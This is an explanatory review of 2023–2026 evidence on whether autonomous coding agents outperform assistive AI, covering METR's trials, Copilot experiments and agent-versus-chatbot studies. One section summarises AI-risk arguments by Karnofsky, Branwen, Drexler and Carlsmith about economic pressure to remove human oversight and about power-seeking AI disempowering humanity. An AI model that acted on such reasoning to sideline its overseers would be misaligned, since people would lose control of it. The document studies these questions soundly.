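# The productivity premium of autonomous AI agents over assistive AI: evidence from 2023 to 2026

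## What is being compared, and why it matters

The autonomy premium is the extra value people get from an AI agent that works on its own, compared with the best use they could make of AI on the same work while directing it themselves. Researchers have looked for it mainly in programming, because programmers adopted both kinds of tool early and their work leaves dated records of who changed what. The premium also matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI. If agents that plan and act are worth much more than AI that only advises, companies and governments will be under strong pressure to build them, even where they are more dangerous.

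### One bug, three ways of working

Suppose a customer reports that an accounting program drops the last row of exported spreadsheets. A developer with assistive AI reads the report, reproduces the fault and finds the file that holds the export code. As she types the fix, an autocomplete tool proposes the next few lines, which she accepts or rejects. She can also ask in a chat window why the loop stops one row early, then copy the answer into her code. The AI only supplies text, so she runs the tests herself and must act before each step can proceed.

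With an interactive agent, a developer describes a bug in a sentence or two. The AI searches the code, edits several files if needed, runs the tests and tries again when one fails. The developer watches, stops it if it starts rewriting the wrong function, approves the edits and saves the result into the project. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call such a system a "sync agent", because person and machine work at the same time, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They date the shift to sync agents to early 2025.

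An autonomous agent takes over the bug report. In the version that GitHub introduced in May 2025, the developer assigns the report to the agent as she would to a colleague. The agent runs on a cloud machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and files its changes as a draft. Meanwhile, the developer does something else, possibly with other agents running. When the draft is ready, she gets a notification and can accept it or ask for revisions. Demirer and colleagues call this an "async agent".

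The boundary between assistive and autonomous AI is not sharp. Developers can use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code either interactively, in small steps, or by handing over a large task and returning for the result. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the distinction depends on the size of the task and the degree of supervision more than on the technology. For the same reason, a product's name does not reliably show which kind of AI a study examined. GitHub Copilot began in 2022 as autocomplete and has since added both kinds of agent. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classes the code editor Cursor among the "copilots", its word for assistive tools, while *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) counts the Cursor Agent as an autonomous contributor. Both classifications are reasonable for the version and use in question. What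 a study measured therefore depends on what the AI could do at the time and who supervised it.

### Three comparisons

Let V stand for the value of the finished work minus the cost of getting it. That cost includes the price of the AI and the human time that goes into briefing it and into checking, correcting and accepting what it produced (the review cost). Then, for the same work and comparable people,

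autonomy premium = V(autonomous) − max[V(assistive), V(interactive)].

The maximum is there because almost any agent looks good beside an assistant that nobody would choose.

Most of the well-known studies compare AI with no AI, rather than autonomous agents with assistive AI. For instance, Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled three experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those with a code-completion tool finished about 26% more tasks. This is the gain from assistance, and the experiments did not measure what an agent would have added.

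Other researchers compared an agent with an assistant. Chen and colleagues had the same people work with GitHub Copilot and with a coding agent called OpenHands, and wrote that nobody had directly compared the two kinds of tool before. Such a comparison changes two things at once, because the agent can edit files and run commands, and the person can leave it to work unsupervised. Only comparing an autonomous agent with an interactive one varies the supervision while keeping the AI's abilities fixed.

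It is tempting to build the missing comparison by taking one study's effect from another's. Two invented studies show what can go wrong. The first gives an assistant to a team that repairs tangled bugs, and the developer's time per bug falls from 200 minutes to 180, a saving of 10%. The second gives an autonomous agent to a team with routine bugs, and the time falls from 60 minutes to 36, a saving of 40%. Subtract, and autonomy seems to be worth 30 percentage points. Now suppose that someone had tried both tools on both kinds of bug:

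| Developer's minutes per bug | No AI | Assistant | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bugs | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| Tangled bugs | 200 | 180 | 220 |

The agent takes longer than the assistant in both rows. On routine bugs, the developer spends 5 minutes briefing the agent and 16 checking its work. The agent fails half the time, and each failure sends her back to the assistant for 30 minutes, so the average is 5 + 16 + ½ × 30 = 36 minutes. On tangled bugs the agent always fails, which adds 40 minutes of briefing and checking to the 180 she spends with the assistant. The subtraction compared routine bugs with tangled ones, so attributing the difference to the tool was a mistake.

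By the same arithmetic, if the agent fixes a share p of routine bugs correctly, it saves the developer time when 21 + (1 − p) × 30 is less than 30, which means p is above 70%. Quicker checking lowers that threshold, and a better assistant raises it.

A 2023 trial of autocomplete and a 2026 trial of an agent are separated by three years of model development, so subtracting one effect from the other would count all of that progress as a benefit of autonomy. Studies also differ in their starting points. Agarwal and colleagues found a large and lasting rise in activity after open-source projects adopted coding agents, but only in projects that showed no trace of an earlier AI tool. An effect measured against no AI therefore poorly predicts what an agent would add for a team that already has an assistant, as many teams now do.

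### What to count, and how

Time is the simplest measure, but when an agent works alone, a job may take an hour and need only twenty minutes of the developer's attention, so the two have to be measured separately. Researchers with access to a project's records can count output instead, in commits, pull requests or releases. A commit is a saved, reversible change with a short description. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, which other developers can send back or merge into the project. A release is a numbered version packaged for users. The spreadsheet repair might come to three commits, one pull request and a small part of one release. None of these measures shows how valuable the software is to its users, which outside researchers usually have to infer from data such as downloads and ratings.

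The choice of unit can bias the comparison. An autonomous agent writes its own commits and opens its own pull request, whereas an interactive agent, as Demirer and colleagues define it, leaves both to the developer. Counting commits or opened pull requests therefore includes output from the autonomous agent that nobody has yet decided to keep. Gains also tend to shrink between writing code and finishing the product, a pattern known as attenuation. In the same study, three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%.

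Much of the evidence comes from two study designs. One is the randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to tools, or to the order in which they use them, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. The result holds for the people, tasks and tools in the trial, and the tools may be out of date by the time the study is published.

In a matched before-and-after comparison, researchers pair each developer or project that adopted a tool with a similar one that did not, and compare how much each changed after the adoption date. The difference is an effect of the tool only if both would have changed by the same amount without it. This condition fails if, for example, a developer tries an agent because she has just been assigned a big project.

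### The argument about AI risk

AI companies are making their systems more agentic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives user demand as a commercial reason. People disputed whether AI would be agentic before these products existed. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI would by default be a tool, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

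The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2018) that such a world would not last. His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If a human overseer causes half of a trading algorithm's delay, speeding up the machine can at most double the algorithm's speed. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining time, so replacing them with an AI saves a larger share of it, even if the AI is worse in other respects. Branwen gives the example of chess played by teams of humans and computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

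Branwen puts more weight on a second argument, about intelligence. He argues that a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult will learn more efficiently than one that takes its inputs as given. He also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always report instead of acting. This makes the large assumption that the agent has had enough experience to learn when its actions do not help. The invented agent above had not learned that tangled bugs were beyond it, and the developer lost 40 minutes on each attempt. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, and he expects people to prefer agents "unless they’re considerably worse". Measuring how much worse they are has to include the work of checking their output. His point about human delay applies to the comparison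 of autonomous with interactive agents, while his point about learning applies more to the comparison of agents with assistants.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) saw no compelling practical reason to build the most worrying kind of agent, a single self-modifying one with general abilities and goals of its own. He argued that people value AI for services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and that a collection of specialised systems could provide all of these and also develop new ones. But he counts stable agents with bounded tasks among the services and calls them useful. An agent that takes a bug report and returns a repair fits his scheme, so even a very large productivity premium for such agents would not refute him.

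Drexler divides decisions by urgency when he considers human control. In missile guidance and financial trading, the need for speed favours giving the machine control. High-level strategy leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He and Branwen agree about trading algorithms but disagree about how many other decisions are like trading. Drexler himself concedes the weak point in his position, that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. A company that gives AI bug reports, then whole features, then whole products may never reach a step that looks like a change of kind.

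Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) includes usefulness in a six-premise argument about how AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith initially put the probability of this outcome at about 5%, then at more than 10% in a May 2022 note. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build systems with three properties: advanced capability, an understanding of what gaining power would bring about, and "agentic planning". Carlsmith defines agentic planning as using a model of the world to make plans towards an objective and then carrying them out.

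Carlsmith's main reason for expecting those incentives is usefulness. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, and an AI that cannot do so will be severely limited. But he is wary of this reasoning because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting that an AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task. When he wrote, for example, it was unclear whether language models like GPT-3 did any high-level planning, which one might have expected writing complex code to require. Planning might also come from a combination of parts, none of which has all three properties. People might do some of the checking, though he finds it plausible that efficiency would push the slower humans out. If systems of the kind he fears turned out not to be uniquely useful, that would be "a substantial source of comfort".

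Evidence on coding tools bears on this premise only indirectly, because an interactive agent may plan as much as an autonomous one. Carlsmith notes that planning could be useful even in a system that only predicts or advises. So even if removing the supervisor did not raise productivity, agentic planning could still be very valuable, and the pressure to build systems that do it would remain. The comfort he describes would be better supported if agents failed to beat ordinary assistants on work that seems to call for planning.

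## Trials of AI tools against working without AI

The first trials of AI tools against unaided work tested autocomplete. In spring 2022, Sida Peng and colleagues recruited 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, some with GitHub Copilot and some without. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives the average times as 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 56%. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) notes that the groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished.

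Peng and colleagues published the result in 2023. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes how the result of this one short exercise, run by GitHub's own researchers, became the most repeated productivity figure in the work it surveys. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to generalise from it: writing a very basic web server is unlike most software work, and the model behind Copilot had probably seen many similar programs in training.

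Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen groups of developers access to Copilot at various dates from September 2022 to late 2023, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. The pooled gain was 26%, much smaller than Peng's 56% reduction in time per task. The gap is wider than the two percentages suggest, because someone who takes 56% less time per task can do more than twice as many tasks in a day, while completing 26% more tasks corresponds to spending about 21% less time on each.

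The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Weekly output varied widely between developers, and many of those with access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails five months later raised the figure to about 42%. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who actually used the tool. For example, if 40% of an invited group used it and the whole group completed 10% more work, the gain per user would be 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25%. This scaling also magnifies the noise. Cui and colleagues estimated that commits rose by 14% and code compilations by 38%, but with standard errors of 10 and 13 points, these figures are too rough to show at which stage of the work Copilot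 helped most.

At Microsoft, the only company to supply hire dates and job levels, recent hires and junior staff completed significantly more work with Copilot, but longer-serving and senior developers did not. The trial ended in May 2023, when developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. The same problem recurred, more seriously, two years later.

Some early trials found no gain. Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference in completion time between Copilot and the conventional autocomplete that programmers already had. According to Robbes and colleagues, the participants failed tasks more often with Copilot because it suggested incorrect code, but they still preferred it.

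### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they already contributed to. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

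Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecast, a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. METR supplied the code editor Cursor and some basic training, and most participants used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models at the time. If AI was not allowed, developers could still use search engines. They reported the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

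METR defined each task before randomly assigning whether the developer could use AI, which avoids a weakness of the company trials. When trials measure output by counting it, a developer with AI may appear more productive just by splitting the same work into more pull requests or writing longer code that does the same thing. Developers in METR's trial still had some freedom in how thoroughly they did each task.

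The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + error,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional effect of AI is e^β − 1. The forecast is in the equation because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. A simple comparison of average times would show AI adding 34%. With the forecasts taken into account, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

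Nobody had expected this. Becker and colleagues had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates and the measurement come to:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
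| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took, and weeks of using it on their own projects hardly changed their minds.

A gap this wide casts doubt on any survey in which workers estimate their own gains, including one that METR ran later. Butler and colleagues had seen a milder sign of this gap when they gave Copilot to a random group of engineers at a large software company for three weeks. The engineers' belief that such tools are useful rose with regular use, but their trust in the code the tools produce did not. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found the same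 pattern across studies, with mostly positive results based on opinion and many more neutral and negative ones among objective measurements and statistically tested results.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is over-optimism: developers kept using AI because they thought it was helping. They were free to work without it, so if they had been able to tell when it was slowing them down, they would have put it aside, and AI should not have slowed them much on average.

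Two more causes concern what the developers knew. AI tools slowed them more on types of task they already had a lot of experience with, while several praised the AI for help with unfamiliar tools or tests. The developers also knew a great deal about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why a particular line had to stay because of old data. Without this knowledge, the AI was like a new contributor to the project, as one developer put it.

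The remaining two causes are limits of the AI. Developers said that it performed badly on large, complex projects, sometimes making stray changes in other parts of the code that they had to find and remove. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and used the time to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, in a setting where projects had high standards and the reviewer could have written the code quickly.

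This account is plausible but not firmly established. It is based on interviews and comparisons of small subgroups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, so inexperience might explain the slowdown. But those who had used it were slowed by about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. Cursor may take a long time to master, or that developer may have become slower at working without it, but one person's data is not enough to tell.

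Another objection is that developers used the extra time to do more with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast length of the task, though this difference could easily be due to chance. But developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what the objection implies. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, a benefit that completion time doesn't measure. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

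The slowdown remained in every check of the measurements. Developers reported their own times, which gave a slowdown of 24% on tasks where screen recordings gave 25%. Among developers who finished every task assigned to them, the slowdown was 21%. Some tasks had not been through review when the study ended, but even under extreme assumptions about how long those reviews would take, the estimated slowdown was between 14% and 23%.

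The small number of people is a more serious limitation. The analysis treats the 246 tasks as independent evidence, although they came from 16 developers. If AI helps some developers and hinders others, 16 is a small sample for estimating the average effect, and the real uncertainty is greater than the published interval indicates. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to most programmers, and they say it is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

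The trial also does not test autonomy. METR's participants did use Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and its chat on 48%, so *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) goes too far when it classes every earlier productivity study, including METR's, as a study of completion or chat tools. But as Robbes and colleagues note, the agent had limited abilities and developers used it interactively. METR therefore measured the value of a mixture of assistive and interactive AI against no AI.

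In the recordings, developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for the AI, so doing other work during those pauses would have saved little. To save more, they would have needed an agent that they could leave alone for much longer and whose work needed little repair. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, METR found that autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but they usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer would still have had to finish the job.

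### How the result compares with other trials

METR's slowdown seems less surprising when compared with other research in realistic conditions. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity with and without AI, ten of them randomised. It used Hedges' g to put times and counts on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The average across all studies was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

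That average combines very different results from different settings. In laboratory studies, where people mostly do short, self-contained exercises, the effect was 0.73. In companies it was 0.19 and in open-source projects 0.01, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues rated the trials by Peng and by Cui at high risk of bias, and METR's at the middle grade, "some concerns". Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 and the others 0.50, although with so few studies this gap could be due to chance.

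The gains at companies could still be substantial despite the small figure, because g measures an effect relative to the variation between people. Developers at Microsoft made about 9 commits a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of about 15. If Copilot had raised everyone's commits by 26%, g would have been only about 0.16. The same percentage gain would produce a much larger g in a laboratory task that everyone completes in a similar time.

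Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication, and the average stayed roughly level from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The evidence for this is weak because most of the studies tested Copilot or other early tools, only two involved Cursor, and a running average responds slowly to new results. Their search also ended in early December 2025, too early to capture much research on the agents developers were using by then.

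Individual field experiments disagree in the same way. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents at Microsoft, cites randomised field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant increase. Far fewer studies find slower work than find no measurable effect, partly because of what researchers chose to measure. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research they reviewed, and a typical study used about five. A trial that counts pull requests could show no change, or even a gain, when developers were taking longer over each piece of work.

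### The follow-up from August 2025

By the summer of 2025, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. In August, METR began a second trial with the same basic design, and it later published the results as a warning about its own method (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

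The returning developers now took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. Still, the difference between the original group, which was 19% slower with AI, and the returning developers, who were 18% faster, is large. A rough calculation from the two published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a difference of that size only a few times in a hundred. But the ten who returned were not randomly selected from the original sixteen, and their work may have changed along with their tools.

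METR believes that the new figures probably understate how much AI helped these developers, mainly because of selection effects. More developers than before told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Those who turned down the trial for this reason probably expected more from AI than those who joined, so if their expectations were even roughly right, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

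METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which added to the problem by giving reluctant developers less reason to accept working without AI. This, too, biases the estimate towards too small a gain. The refusals are partly a response to the lower pay, and METR cannot say how many developers would have agreed at the old rate.

Those who did take part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. If AI saved 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest, the average saving on tasks of similar length would be 20%. If the developer withheld half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving would drop to about 13%, because such tasks would make up only a third of those submitted.

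Some participants also failed to complete tasks after the coin toss had ruled out AI, and one completed none of them. In the first trial, only seven tasks without AI and six with it went unfinished. In the second, the unfinished tasks were probably those that would have taken longest without AI, so leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was and again understates the gain from AI.

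The recorded times are unreliable and could bias the result in either direction. For example, a task that would take fifty minutes by hand might take an hour with an agent but need only twenty minutes of the developer's attention, because she works on something unrelated while the agent runs. Logging only her attention would show a 60% reduction in time, while logging the full hour would show a 20% increase. If she runs several agents at once, she may not know how to divide her time between them. METR considers this problem less serious than the selection effects, but it matters a great deal for the autonomy premium because the method works worst for the people who come closest to using agents autonomously.

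Time saved can also exaggerate the value of AI. Some developers told METR that when they had an agent, they chose different tasks that suited its strengths, which is known as task substitution. If an agent takes one hour to write a tool that would have taken ten by hand, the measured saving is nine hours, even though the developer might never have thought the tool worth ten hours of work. Others said that the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they had AI. Writing extra tests would make AI look slower while improving the product, and careless work would make AI look faster while making the product worse.

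METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much it grew after early 2025. It thinks some growth is likely, largely because of what participants told it. Those reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants in the first trial also said they were faster, and METR acknowledges that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

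A blogger writing as TFD (2026) made a rough estimate of how much the missing tasks and people might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data that METR released and finds an average time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. For the developer who gained most, it was 25%. The average rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The true average could be above 20%, because nobody knows whether the missing tasks resembled any that developers submitted.

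The refusals are evidence of demand for AI, since these people turned down paid work on their own projects rather than give it up. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But demand is a poor measure of productivity, because most developers in the first trial also chose to keep a tool that had slowed them down. The refusals are even weaker evidence about autonomy, because a developer who will not work without AI may be content with an assistant, or with an agent that needs constant supervision.

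METR is considering several changes to the design, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning set tasks would stop developers from withholding the tasks best suited to AI, but would bring back the artificial exercises METR had wanted to avoid. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also prevent this withholding, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. All of these designs still require someone to give up AI. Letting everyone use AI and varying only how closely they supervise it would remove the main reason for refusing and would measure the autonomy premium directly.

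## Experiments that set agents against assistants

In a few small experiments, every participant used AI and only the kind of AI varied. Chen and colleagues ran one in April and May 2025 with 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three quarters of them had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and browse the web.

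Students did the same type of task with both tools. Some collected and analysed data from the web, such as house sales in a town in Hawaii. Others fixed a bug in a Python library or added a feature, such as a dark mode for charts. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Copilot, the students could choose that model or several others of similar strength, so the model probably explains little of the difference.

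| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's active time per correct task | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Time including the agent's own work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The standard errors suggest that each student's work with each tool counts once, which would mean 5 successes out of 20 with Copilot and 12 out of 20 with OpenHands. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 64 percentage points.

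The times are less reliable, because they cover only the tasks that students solved. The Copilot average therefore comes from about five people and covers a different mix of tasks, since nobody solved either data task without OpenHands. Chen and colleagues report a significant difference in active time (p = 0.01), but based on the standard errors alone (6.2 and 2.8 minutes), the results are consistent with a saving of anywhere from about zero to 26 minutes.

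Much of the saved effort was routine work. With Copilot, students had to install the right version of Python and the required packages by hand, which took one student about eight minutes. They also had to run and test the code themselves. OpenHands did most of this work. Any AI that can run commands would save the same effort, including an interactive agent that someone watches.

The students found OpenHands less mentally demanding and said it let them do things they could not have done before. But they saw no clear difference in speed or satisfaction, and most leaned towards Copilot for future work. 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and one complained to the agent that it had created ten files of more than a thousand lines each. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so independent researchers need to repeat the main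 result.

### What the waiting time is worth

Chen and colleagues measured students' active time with OpenHands by adding up the gaps between the agent's last action and its first action after the student's next message, when the student was reading the result, perhaps testing it, and writing the next instruction. This measure left out the remaining 15.4 minutes per correct task, when the agent was working. The students had nothing else to do while they waited, so the wait still took up their time, and one described "just kind of sitting there".

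Suppose that a person can use a share u of the waiting time for other work. The task then costs

12.5 + 15.4 × (1 − u) minutes

of that person's time, compared with 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

| Share of the wait put to use | Person's time with the agent | Compared with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 minutes | 11% more |
| Half | 20.2 minutes | 20% less |
| All | 12.5 minutes | 50% less |

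On these averages, the agent saves time if the person can use more than about 18% of the wait. Its higher rate of correct solutions does not depend on using the wait. Even a student who watched the screen throughout was more likely to have a working solution after 40 minutes with the agent than with the assistant.

How much of a wait people can use depends on its length and predictability. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Their waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. One said that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run because the agent was looking in the wrong folder, but most could not follow the agent's log well enough to learn much from it.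 Eleven switched to other work, which often held their attention longer than they intended, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

The formula leaves out the time a developer loses when she switches between tasks. Suppose the 15.4 minutes come as five waits of about three minutes, and she uses half of each for other work but needs a minute to refocus afterwards. The task now takes 20.2 + 5 = 25.2 minutes of her time, and the advantage over Copilot is gone. If the same 15.4 minutes came as one uninterrupted wait, she would lose only one minute, for a total of 21.2. An agent that works for a long stretch without needing help therefore saves more time than one that works for the same total time in short bursts. This gain comes from autonomy itself, since an interactive agent with the same abilities would keep interrupting her.

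Pu and colleagues tried to make the short waits useful by adding a second chat window, where people could ask about the running job and plan the next step. In a test, the 16 participants switched away less and felt that they made more progress, but they also reported a higher mental workload. The developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026) filled the time by starting more agents. Students in Chen's experiment could hardly do this because each had one task at a time. With OpenHands, waiting took up more than half of the elapsed time, compared with about 4% in METR's trial.

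### Two modes of the same product

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between companies' products. In Ask mode, Copilot answers questions in a chat panel. In Agent mode, it finds the relevant files, edits them and proposes commands to run. The 24 developers in the study worked on the kind of tasks a newcomer gets when joining an existing project.

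Agent mode cut the average completion time by 61.7% compared with Ask mode. The developers' workload fell by 57.4% on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. The code was not significantly more correct, although a moderate gain or loss could easily go undetected in a sample of 24.

This pattern is almost the reverse of Chen's, where correctness rose and elapsed time stayed about the same. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues chose hard problems and stopped the clock at 40 minutes, so developers who worked too slowly were counted as failing. If Appelt and Glauben's developers could solve most of their tasks in either mode, an advantage for the agent would appear mainly as speed. The better models available by 2026 could also have shortened the waits. A drop in total completion time is stronger evidence for the agent than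 a drop in active time, because the developer benefits even without finding another use for the wait.

Ask mode is a weak baseline, however. Copilot also has an Edit mode, which proposes changes to files the user selects, so developers don't have to copy code out of a chat window. A weak baseline can considerably overstate the benefit of autonomy. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), people doing tasks in web interfaces took 242 seconds on average with a chat assistant and 182 seconds with an assistant that guided them inside the interface. An agent working alone was faster than both, but 60 seconds of its advantage over chat could also be gained with the better assistant. The agent was also significantly less accurate than people with guidance.

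A lighter workload is valuable even when a task takes just as long. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon (2026) let people manage a website's content by hand or delegate the steps to an agent, and concluded that the main benefit of such a system may be saving effort rather than time. But some of the effort people save is thinking. Appelt and Glauben observed developers moving from active collaboration to passive supervision in Agent mode, and they worry that developers could become too reliant on the agent and lose skills.

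### Code that its owner does not understand

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people know about their code after an agent has written it. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to an agent or a chatbot, both running on GPT-4.1. The agent edited the students' files and let them accept or reject its changes. The chatbot could not see their code, answered questions about syntax with a few generic lines, and refused to do more.

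The students had up to 50 minutes to program a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The researchers then asked them, without warning, 12 questions about their own code. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button and a new way to win, and this time everyone had only the chatbot.

The agent group finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. But they knew less about the code they had submitted:

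| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the two-snippet question, so the agent users barely recognised their own programs. That question is partly a test of memory, and people naturally remember what they have typed, so the gap on the purpose of the code is more worrying. The groups did equally well on the effects of a change, perhaps because those questions were too easy, or because agent users had learned how the website behaved without learning how the code worked. Knowing the behaviour may be enough for someone who will only direct an agent, but it is much less useful to someone looking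 for a subtle fault.

Agent users lost most of their lead when the agent was taken away. They met 4 percentage points more of the requirements for the new features than the chatbot group, with a 95% interval from 16 points fewer to 24 more. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. These two estimates are less certain than the total, because the researchers randomised the tool but did not randomise how well students understood the code, and able students may both understand more and program better. The researchers also note that the agent group did worse than the chatbot group when starting accuracy was held equal. The total effect, which is close to zero, is the fairer measure, though, because a developer who uses an agent keeps the better starting code.

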